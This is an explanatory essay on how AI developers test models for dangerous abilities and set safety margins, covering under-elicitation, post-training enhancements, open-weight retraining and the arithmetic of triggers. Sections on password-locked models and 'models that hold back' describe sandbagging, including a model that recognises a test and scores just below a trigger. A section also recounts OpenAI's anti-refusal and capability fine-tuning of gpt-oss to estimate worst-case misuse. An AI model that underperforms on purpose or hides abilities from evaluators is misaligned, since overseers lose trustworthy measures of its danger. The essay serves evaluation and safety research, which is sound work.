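Readers of a published evaluation need to know these settings because they matter so much, but academic papers often omit them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among full texts on reasoning models, only 21.2% report whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Only 18.4% of full texts give the date of the test.

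The papers also tend to test old models. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for most papers. The evidence is better for the 746 papers that state a date and have a model with a score on the index, and their median gap was smaller, at 3.52 points.

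Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they did not rerun any tests, so their audit does not measure how much higher the scores would have been with better elicitation. They calculate how small losses might add up. If a test falls short in nine ways and each cuts the model's performance by 5%, 63% of that performance remains. If each cuts it by 10%, 39% remains. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but good scaffolding can make up for some other weaknesses. The audit is weak evidence about developers' own danger tests, which are usually better resourced than those in academic papers. It does show that a regulator could not use most academic results to argue that a model is below a danger level.

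### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Testers rarely know whether they have drawn out all of a model's ability, because they do not know its true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

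The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. The models usually imitated a weak model called Pythia-1B, which has about a seventh as many parameters.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well, except at explaining faults in code, where the model stayed well below its true level however many examples it saw. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the model's ability in the others, even when each subject had its own password.

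Poor examples were much less useful. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below its real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, for which the company had fine-tuned the model on examples written by an earlier Claude.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no examples. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability on code and on explaining faults in code. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that got few problems right, which left few right answers to reinforce.

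These results suggest that fine-tuning is a good check for hacking ability, where examples exist and a computer can mark the answers. It is a weaker check for biological weapons ability, because few people could write a good example of the dangerous work and marking a model's answer may require a laboratory. No good examples exist for abilities beyond those of any human expert.

Real hidden abilities may also be harder to recover than these. When the researchers locked a toy model from the start of its training instead of afterwards, unlocking it took two to four times as much data. They also note that this kind of fine-tuning does not measure what a model gains from new tools, so a developer who has fine-tuned a model still needs to get the scaffolding right.

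### Models that hold back

Besides failings by the testers, a model's response to the test itself can lower its score. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that it is in a test, based on signs such as an artificial file name or an implausibly convenient task. A model that recognises a test may still try as hard as usual, so awareness does not establish sandbagging (holding back on purpose), but it is a reason to look for it.

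A model could fail certain tests by its own choice or because its developer trained it to fail them. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the second case with Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from inspectors. Shah and colleagues note that active elicitation by outsiders also guards against this, because it can reveal that someone has altered the model to fail.

A fixed margin is a poor defence against models that hold back ability. Developers can estimate sampling error from the number of tasks. They can also estimate how much weak elicitation lowers a score, because the score usually climbs as testers add tokens or tools, which suggests how much further it might go. When a model holds back, its score may not climb in this way. A password-locked model tested without its password scores low, and the score hardly changes between runs, so its confidence interval is narrow and its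 results look trustworthy.

In those experiments, the researchers chose how much ability the model hid. A margin of 20 points on the 60% suite would protect the developer from a model that hides 10 points but not from one that hides 40, and the developer can't tell from past models which kind the next one will be. Recognising a test and judging how badly to do are also abilities, and they are likely to improve along with the dangerous ones. A model that knew the trigger could aim to score just below it, wherever the developer set it.

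The developer therefore needs other kinds of evidence. Fine-tuning is one, though the locked models showed its limits. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never makes a serious attempt, and it recovered nothing when the researchers started from a model that produced random text. Another is the trend across a family of models, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests monitoring. If a new model is much better than the last at ordinary programming but no better at hacking, the testers should find out why before they trust the hacking score.

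*Safety case template for frontier AI* treats sandbagging as hypothetical, and as less relevant when the only concern is human misuse. The second claim has some merit, because a model that underperforms for testers may also underperform for criminals. But the argument is much weaker for models that someone might steal or that the developer releases openly, because a criminal who has the weights can fine-tune the model to draw out the hidden ability.

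### When to stop

Developers can always push the methods in this section further, so they have to decide when to stop. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim for the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as "a motivated bad actor would carry out", but they see "no clear boundary" that would show testers when they have done enough. Testers could avoid this problem by always doing more than an attacker would, but Shah and colleagues consider that too conservative and "not a good use of effort for improving safety".

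Testers have good reason to do more than an average attacker would. Severe harm takes only one success, so the ability that matters is that of the most capable person who would really try it. That person's methods also spread. AISI notes that as the price per token falls, more people will be able to afford results that are prohibitively expensive today. For hacking tests at least, a budget of a few thousand dollars reveals a good deal more ability than the usual one.

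One argument against trying to outdo every attacker is that it is hardly possible, since testers have a few weeks before a release, while attackers have years and can share what they learn. Another is that the strongest attackers may gain the least from the model. A state with its own skilled hackers can do much of the damage without help, and testing with similar resources reveals little about how much more dangerous the model makes anyone else. Researchers could also strengthen safeguards instead of trying more prompts.

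These positions are closer than they look, because a developer can test to the level of a strong misuser without outdoing every attacker, as long as it specifies who that misuser is. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A developer who fears a criminal gang could set a level for each of these and test up to it, then do the same for a state if a state is part of the threat.

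Company policies already lean this way but are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that promises to match its elicitation to the resources "available to actors in threat models relevant to each tracked capability". The review scored this 75% for elicitation rather than higher, partly because the framework does not say what resources it assumes. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether it stopped elicitation too soon.

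Another approach is to stop when further effort no longer raises the score. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough that raising them further would not let a model solve harder tasks. This works where scores level off, as they did on HealthBench. It gives no stopping point for hacking, where the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. Even when scores level off, that shows only that more effort with the same method no longer helps. The model in Project Naptime would have looked just as weak after any number of runs with its old scaffolding.

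*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out all of a model's abilities. That is right, but some stopping points are easier to defend than others. *Safety case template for frontier AI* asks developers to document the elicitation work and give independent reviewers the report and transcripts of the individual runs. From the transcripts, reviewers can see whether the model failed because a task was too hard, or because it ran out of tokens, refused, or could not get a tool to work. In the last three cases, the testers stopped too early, however much effort they had planned.

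## Improvement after the test

Even a sound test result goes out of date, because the developer usually keeps training the model and outsiders keep improving the scaffolding and tools around it. Anyone who has the weights, whether they were published or stolen, can also retrain the model for purposes the developer never tested. These improvements after the main training run, called post-training enhancements, can push a correctly tested model past the danger level.

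AISI saw the effect of continued training when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute tested one version of the model and later received a newer one. The newer version finished a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also finished AISI's other simulated network attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Anyone who relied on the earlier test would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

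Better scaffolding is harder to notice because the weights stay the same. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper about coding agents that extend their own tools, points out that company policies mostly call for a new assessment after a training event, such as a finished post-training run or a jump in effective compute, so gains from scaffolding alone can go unassessed.

Evaluators can allow for later improvement by giving their conclusion an expiry date. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, based on "an aggressive extrapolation" of its time-horizon measure over the next six months. METR also said it could not rule out a break in the trend.

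### Compute-equivalent gain

To leave room for later improvement, a developer needs some idea of its likely size. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement:

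compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C′* is the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score.

In one case, researchers had a version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each of a set of mathematical word problems, and fine-tuned a copy of the model, called a verifier, to predict which solutions were right. The system then submitted the solution the verifier rated highest. With this method, a model with 6.7 billion parameters beat a model with 175 billion parameters that the researchers had only fine-tuned to give correct answers.

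Both models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the larger one used about 26 times as much. The smaller model did better, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 26.

The method took little compute to set up. The verifier trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens per solution. This comes to about 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the tokens in the original training run. But each answer then took about 200 times as much compute as before.

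When there is no larger model for a direct comparison, Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain from how much scores rise with training compute. On another mathematics test, about 200 times more training compute had raised scores from 52% to 72%. An improved verifier added 8 points, so its gain was equivalent to about 200^(8/20), or 8, times more training compute. By the same formula, a gain of 5 would add about 6 points on that test and a gain of 26 about 12. These point values would differ on a test where scores rise faster or slower with compute.

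Davidson and colleagues calculated gains for over a dozen enhancements from published papers. Most were above 5 and many were above 20. Some examples show how much the gains and costs vary:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
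| Prompting it to reason step by step | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding that searches through many attempts | over 10 on coding | none | about 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

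The one-time cost of an improvement was typically below 1% of the cost of training compute, and sometimes below 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so these shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Far more people can afford those sums than can afford to train a leading model. The figures leave out labour, which can cost more than the computing. The improved verifier needed people to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over 1,100 hours even at five seconds a label.

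The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best. Some of the large models in the comparisons were also poorly trained for their size, which makes an enhancement look better. Davidson and colleagues found a much smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they recalculated it with newer models.

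A high gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. One of their calculations for a mathematics model gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they say that some estimates from this method seem implausibly high.

Compute-equivalent gain cannot be measured for tasks that a model cannot attempt without tools. For example, no amount of extra training would let a model without a browser look something up online, so the benefit of adding a browser cannot be expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because many developers worry most about agents with tools.

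Davidson and colleagues still advised developers to use a safety buffer. A developer could create one by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass.

### A forecast of the yearly gain

A developer that wants its margin to last a year needs to know how fast these gains accumulate. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024). They sorted published enhancements from 2020 to 2023 into five groups, such as tools and scaffolding, and guessed how much each would help on an average task. Their central estimate was that the total compute-equivalent gain had grown about tenfold a year.

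The hardest part was deciding how to combine the gains from different enhancements. By late 2023, Lifland and colleagues' running totals for the five groups of enhancements were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying these would give an implausible gain of over 800 million, so they gave the smaller totals less weight. They multiplied the largest total by the second largest raised to the power 0.6, the third raised to the power 0.36, and so on, which gives about 45,000.

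The figure of 0.6 was a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. With 0.3 the total would be about 1,200, and with 0.8 about 2.4 million. Yearly growth varies less, from about fourfold to about fortyfold over the same range.

Lifland and colleagues wrote that "we do not want readers to take this number too seriously". They described much of the work as guesswork and published it to get comments before running experiments. They knew of errors in both directions, which they expected to roughly cancel out. Part of the apparent progress comes from extra computing power, because newer enhancements often use more of it per answer. But they had probably missed many enhancements, or could not put a number on them.

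The trend does not follow any single model, which is the more important problem for a safety margin. Researchers developed each new technique on whichever model they were using, and many techniques work better on larger models. Lifland and colleagues expected gains on one fixed model to slow over time and perhaps reach a ceiling. For example, they thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. A tenfold yearly gain is therefore probably too high an estimate for a model several years old, but their data could not show when the slowdown would begin.

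### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In the same month, METR published an experiment that did keep the underlying model fixed. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, hard science questions and rough numerical estimates. METR chose ordinary tasks because it wanted to learn how much elicitation adds, not whether GPT-4 was dangerous. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its agents' scores had levelled off.

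METR first measured the effect of OpenAI's post-training by putting successive versions of GPT-4 into the same simple scaffold. The raw model, straight from its main training run, completed 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points). The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% (plus or minus 6 points). This 25-point gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

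METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffolding. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and interpreting images. In the last and strongest setup, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step, and another model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. The score reached 38% (plus or minus 6), a rise of 8 points that was not statistically significant.

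METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, though it still expected "substantial headroom to remain". The lack of a statistically significant difference is weak reassurance, because a safety margin has to allow for the upper end of the plausible range. If the errors in the two scores were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about zero to about 16 points.

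METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks that it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, and for some families it first checked that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least some of the tasks. This may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the raw model's 5% may be too low.

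The estimates might also be too low. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on tasks like METR's, and more dangerous tasks might leave more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which offered a limited kind of training, and had not tried some obvious techniques. It had also put most of its effort into GPT-4, so GPT-3.5's score may have been too low. That would make the step between the two generations look too large, and the gains from post-training look small by comparison.

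The poor prompts for the raw model affect only the first rise, from 5% to 30%. The limited fine-tuning and the untried techniques affect the second, from 30% to 38%, so it is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate. The second rise is the one a developer can use to estimate how much outsiders might add to a finished product.

METR also ran two popular open-source scaffolds with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its simplest one.

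### Later measurements on a fixed model

Several later studies found small or shrinking gains from scaffolding. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) used SWE-bench, a set of software problems, to compare the best models in a simple scaffold with the best combinations of model and outside scaffold. In late 2024, outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but the gap has since shown signs of closing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolding now matters less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold builders are behind the latest models.

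In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether AI companies' own coding products would beat its general-purpose scaffolds. It re-estimated the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Neither product was clearly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR randomly resampled the data many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

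METR suggests one reason for this is that people mostly use these products interactively and correct the agent as it goes, whereas METR's agents worked alone. This limitation is important for a safety margin because a criminal using the same product would also correct the agent.

Vaughan (2026) describes a study that comes closer to the evidence needed to set a safety margin. Researchers kept one model fixed and ran it in 35 successive releases of a scaffold, Qwen Code CLI, on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. But with only 50 problems, the standard error of each rate is about 6.5 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a slow improvement.

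Other results show large gains. *The Harness Effect* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark with a minimal scaffold and 78% with Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 also differed by more than 35 points between harnesses, long after OpenAI had begun training its models to act as agents.

The evidence of large gains is strongest for hacking. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that an imagined attacker with only eight hours on one H100, a common AI chip, or the equivalent could improve an agent's result on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score, without outside help. A gain of that size would take a model from 45% to 63% on the suite with the 60% danger level. As with larger token budgets, the attacker benefits from being able to check whether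 an attempt worked, and Wei and colleagues add that the attacker has a financial reason to keep going.

*CyberEvolver* (2026) describes a system that studies an agent's failed attempts on a target, rewrites the scaffold and tries again, with at most 16 versions per target. The system did better than the original scaffold with 16 attempts. *CyberEvolver* takes this as evidence that the method raises the limit of what the agent can do, rather than just giving it more chances to succeed by luck.

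These findings conflict less than they seem to. The studies that found little improvement mostly replaced a competent scaffold with another of the same general kind. The large gains came when the first scaffold lacked something important, such as a memory of earlier steps, or when the method kept adapting to the task.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes a hypothesis that would explain the pattern and an experiment to test it. The experiment would keep the model fixed and give it more freedom in stages: no tools at first, then the ability to run tests, then code search as well, and finally the ability to write new tools during a run and keep them. The hypothesis is that gains shrink within each of the earlier stages but jump when the model moves to a stage that gives it access to something new. In the last stage, the ceiling could rise during a single run.

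METR's 2024 conclusion therefore holds up fairly well for software tasks and familiar kinds of scaffolding, but not as a general rule. A developer could use it to justify a small allowance for better prompts and more polished tools. It would be a poor guide to the effect of a new kind of tool, and a developer should trust it least for hacking.

Most of these studies compare strong and weak scaffolds that existed at the same time, so they measure under-elicitation. An allowance for later improvement has to cover the difference between the best scaffold on the day of the test and the best one a year or two later, with the same weights. Only one of these studies, on Qwen Code CLI, follows a scaffold through time. Developers could measure the difference directly by rerunning their old models with current scaffolds, which would show how much improvement earlier margins should have allowed for.

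### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to consider retraining as well as scaffolding. OpenAI had to do so in August 2025, when it was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that safety tests of such a model should cover the reasonable ways a malicious user could modify it.

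Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI's researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker could not train such a model from scratch but had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They then used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

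They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. Because it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real procedures for it to find.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version and added 10 percentage points for later improvement would have estimated the model's score at about half the expert baseline. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding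 mistakes in procedures.

The hacking scores hardly improved. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but its gain on the professional-level ones was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the more realistic practice networks without hints. Other techniques, such as having the model choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. By extrapolation, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

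Wallace and colleagues explain that anti-refusal training and web search, which had helped most in biology, were of little use here. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, and web searches gave it useful information only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to act as an agent. This agrees with METR's finding that a well-trained agent is hard to improve, although here the researchers had the weights and a far larger budget than METR.

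The retrained gpt-oss-120b was still less capable than o3 on average, though it did about as well as o3 on average in four outside tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in biology or hacking even after this training, and OpenAI released it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was not a true worst case. Their scaffolds were simple, their hacking data included no newly discovered flaws in real software, and they did not put back the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Later attackers could remove all three limits. Better scaffolding might also correct the model's poor time management and tendency to give up early, so the hacking result may become outdated sooner than the biology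 result.

### Hosted models and published weights

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and gives users access through its own service. If someone publishes a scaffold that greatly improves the model's hacking, the developer can retest the model with it, then add restrictions or withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may need a smaller margin if it monitors how people use its model and blocks risky enhancements. The margin then has to cover only the improvements made before the developer can notice a problem and act, or before the next scheduled test.

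A developer cannot recall published weights. Wallace and colleagues note that no meaningful intervention is possible after release, so OpenAI put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already do with existing models. The safety margin for an open-weight model has to cover any way of making it more capable that anyone discovers while people can still run it.

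The forecast by Lifland and colleagues shows how large the difference could be. If gains grew tenfold a year, the margin for a hosted model that the developer retested after six months would need to cover a compute-equivalent gain of about 3, while the margin for an open model would need to cover a gain of 1,000 over three years. At the forecast's lowest rate, the figures would be about 2 and 63. The three-year figures are probably too high, because gains on one model should slow down, but nobody has measured by how much.

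One argument for a shorter allowance is that attackers will move on to better models. AISI's report cites outside estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, so a stronger open model will probably be available within a year or so, and the old one will then add little to what attackers can do. But the stronger model reduces only the extra danger from the old one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly ahead of the last.

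The shorter margin for a hosted model also depends on keeping the weights secure. A thief who copies them can retrain the model and build new scaffolding for it without the developer's knowledge, and withdrawing the service would not affect the copy. If the developer thinks a capable thief could steal the weights, it should give its hosted model the same margin as an open one.

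## How large the margin should be, and how its size is justified

To set a single trigger, a developer has to convert all the errors in the margin into one unit and add them up. Sampling error is measured in points on the developer's own test, gains from better elicitation usually in points on someone else's test, and forecasts of later improvement in compute-equivalent gains per year.

### Units for a margin

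Score points are the simplest unit for the margin, because the trigger is itself a score. The template policy in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* has the developer publish both the score below which it feels confident that a model has not reached the danger level and its best estimate of what a model at that level would score. The margin is the difference, which anyone can calculate. But the number of points doesn't show how much progress the margin represents. A 20-point margin might last through several generations of models on one test and disappear with the next model on another.

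A margin can be set in effective compute, for example at four doublings. This suits a developer that plans its training runs in compute. But the margin doesn't show how much dangerous ability increases with compute, so the developer has to estimate that separately for each danger. Effective compute also can't be used to measure the benefit of adding a tool such as a browser.

Months are the natural unit for planning safeguards, since a security team needs to know how long it has, but a margin in months depends on a guess about the pace of progress. A margin of four doublings of effective compute lasts 16 months if compute doubles every four months, and eight months if it doubles every two. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that general ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They do not assume a limit on progress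 per calendar year, because AI systems that automate research could speed it up.

A developer can also act when the model reaches a lower tier of ability, for example by using a set of apprentice-level tasks as the trigger for expert-level hacking. METR's template allows this if the easier tasks are prerequisites, meaning that a model that could not do them would very likely lack the dangerous ability too. Such a trigger is easy to understand and needs no conversion. But nobody has measured the distance between the tiers, so an apprentice-level model might be two months or two years from expert level.

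Effective compute is the most convenient of these for adding errors together, and the developer can convert the total into points at the end.

### Adding up the errors on the 60% suite

Suppose again that the danger level is 60% on a suite of 200 independent tasks, and that each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points. The inputs in the table are invented for illustration, except the sampling error, which follows from the size of the suite.

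| Source of error | Median size | Extra allowance to cover all but one case in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Under-elicitation | 1 doubling | 0.5 doublings |
| Improvement before the next test | 1.5 doublings | 1 doubling |
| Sampling error | 0 | 1.14 doublings |

The median is the size that the error exceeds half the time. Sampling error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so its median is zero. Its allowance is the 5.7 points calculated earlier, divided by 5. The median for later improvement corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.8, close to what Lifland and colleagues' central forecast would give for six months.

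The medians add up to 2.5 doublings, or 12.5 points. A trigger at 47.5% would therefore catch only about half of the models that were going to reach the danger level.

The developer could add the three allowances to this in full, but if the errors are independent, they will rarely all be bad at once. For independent errors with roughly normal distributions, the right method is to square the allowances, add the squares and take the square root:

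√(0.5² + 1² + 1.14²) = 1.6 doublings

Together with the medians, this gives a margin of 4.1 doublings, or 20.5 points, and a trigger of 39.5%. Adding every allowance in full gives a margin of 5.1 doublings and a trigger of about 34%. If the errors were independent, the lower trigger would clear about 1 in 300 of the models that go on to reach the danger level, instead of 1 in 20.

### Why the smaller figure is unsafe

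The errors are probably not independent, because some causes affect more than one of them. For example, if the testers' scaffolding lacks a good memory, the score is too low on the day of the test and will rise a lot when somebody adds one. If under-elicitation and later improvement always moved together in this way, the margin would grow only from 4.1 to 4.4 doublings, because the sampling error would still be independent of both.

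A mistake in the exchange rate does much more damage. Suppose a doubling of effective compute is worth 8 points on this suite instead of 5. The median shortfall of 2.5 doublings is then 20 points, so a model that will reach the danger level would typically have a success rate of 40% in the test. The developer would clear such a model about 47% of the time with the trigger at 39.5%, and about 19% of the time even with the trigger at 34%. The wrong exchange rate affects both of the large errors at once, and no formula for combining them would correct it.

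The method also goes wrong if an error is occasionally very large. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points on the ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI corrected two settings. On the 60% suite, a gain of that size would exceed the whole 4.1-doubling margin by 4.5 points, although the example assumes that under-elicitation exceeds 1.5 doublings in only one case in twenty. A developer who has seen such a case should increase the allowance for under-elicitation before considering how to combine it with the others.

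### A model still in training

The margin so far covers a finished model. If training continues, the developer also has to cover the growth before the next test. METR's template calls for a new evaluation when a model has four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. A fourfold increase is two doublings, or 10 points. The developer adds all 10 points to the margin because it intends to use the full increase, and because a thief could copy any version of the model along the way.

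| What the margin includes | Margin in doublings | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Medians only | 2.5 | 47.5% |
| Medians and combined allowances | 4.1 | 39.5% |
| Medians and every allowance in full | 5.1 | 34.3% |
| Combined allowances and growth between tests | 6.1 | 29.5% |
| Every allowance in full and growth between tests | 7.1 | 24.3% |

The gap between tests is the only part of the margin that a developer can shrink at will. Testing after every doubling instead of every second one would raise the trigger from 29.5% to 34.5%, but it would require twice as many tests.

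An open-weight model is much harder to fit into such a scheme. At the lowest rate in Lifland and colleagues' forecast, three years of improvement amount to about six doublings. Using six doublings instead of the 1.5 in the example would lower the trigger to about 17%. The assumption of a constant 5 points per doubling is also least reliable at such low scores, because scores usually rise more slowly near the bottom of a test than in the middle.

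### Borrowing a conventional factor

The example does not show how a developer could defend such inputs to a regulator. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts. They generally agreed that thresholds should be justified and account for uncertainty, but not on how to justify any specific one. Older safety fields have faced the same problem, and one of their solutions is to use a number that everyone already accepts.

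Aircraft structures must withstand 1.5 times the limit load, the largest load designers expect in service. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace the number to the US Army's air corps, which first required it in 1930, only for tail loads, and made it a general design rule in 1934. They find no single origin for it. Engineers had noticed that existing aircraft with an inferred factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, and the number stayed as they gathered more data. It is now part of US federal regulations.

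Toxicologists use a larger factor, dividing the highest dose that caused no observable harm in animals by 100 to set a safe daily dose for people. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) reports that two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration set the figure arbitrarily in the 1950s. They meant it to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and possible interactions between chemicals in food. By the early 1980s, regulators had reinterpreted it as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences among people, which left no allowance for interactions. A later researcher split the two tens into smaller factors and chose values that multiplied to 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

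The default uncertainty factor of 100 has lasted partly because regulators apply it worldwide. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) kept it in October 2026. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* that this worldwide use meant EFSA could not change it alone. They recommend that an international group re-examine its basis.

Companies can't argue a conventional factor down model by model, and an inspector can check it quickly. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, think people use such rules because they are simple and because a decision often can't wait for better data. They add that engineers have chosen some factors because they "work", though that impression may rest on little information.

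Aircraft designers can see what happens when a load exceeds the limit. In 1966 a gust well beyond the design limit broke up a Boeing 707 near Mount Fuji, and in 1985 a Boeing 747 landed after diving 30,000 feet over the Pacific, with forces of up to 5g. AI developers have no comparable record of whether models that went past a trigger enabled severe harm. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that present margins are wide enough, since few models have been near a danger level. Civil engineers have a milder form of this problem. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so their real reserves of strength are generally unknown.

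Aircraft loads can be compared as ratios but test scores cannot, which is a further obstacle to using a factor of 1.5. A model that passes 60% of a test's tasks is not 1.5 times as capable as one that passes 40%. Dividing the 60% danger level by 1.5 gives a trigger of 40%, which is close to the 39.5% in the example only by accident. If the test writers dropped the hardest third of the tasks, the same danger level might become 85%, and the same rule would put the trigger at 57% even though no model had changed.

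Developers could still follow aircraft engineers in listing what their margin covers and what it does not. Zipay and colleagues explain that the 1.5 factor covers loads beyond the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, bad design, variation in material strength or manufacturing errors, which engineers have to control separately. A similar list for the 60% suite would put sampling error, under-elicitation and later improvement under what the margin covers, and faulty tasks, poor proxies and models that deliberately underperform under what it does not.

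### Checking a margin against past errors

A record of how wrong earlier tests turned out to be is a better basis for the margin than an inherited number. Toxicologists have such a record for short animal studies. When a chemical has only a 90-day study, they have to estimate what a two-year study would have found, but many other chemicals have had both, so the results can be compared.

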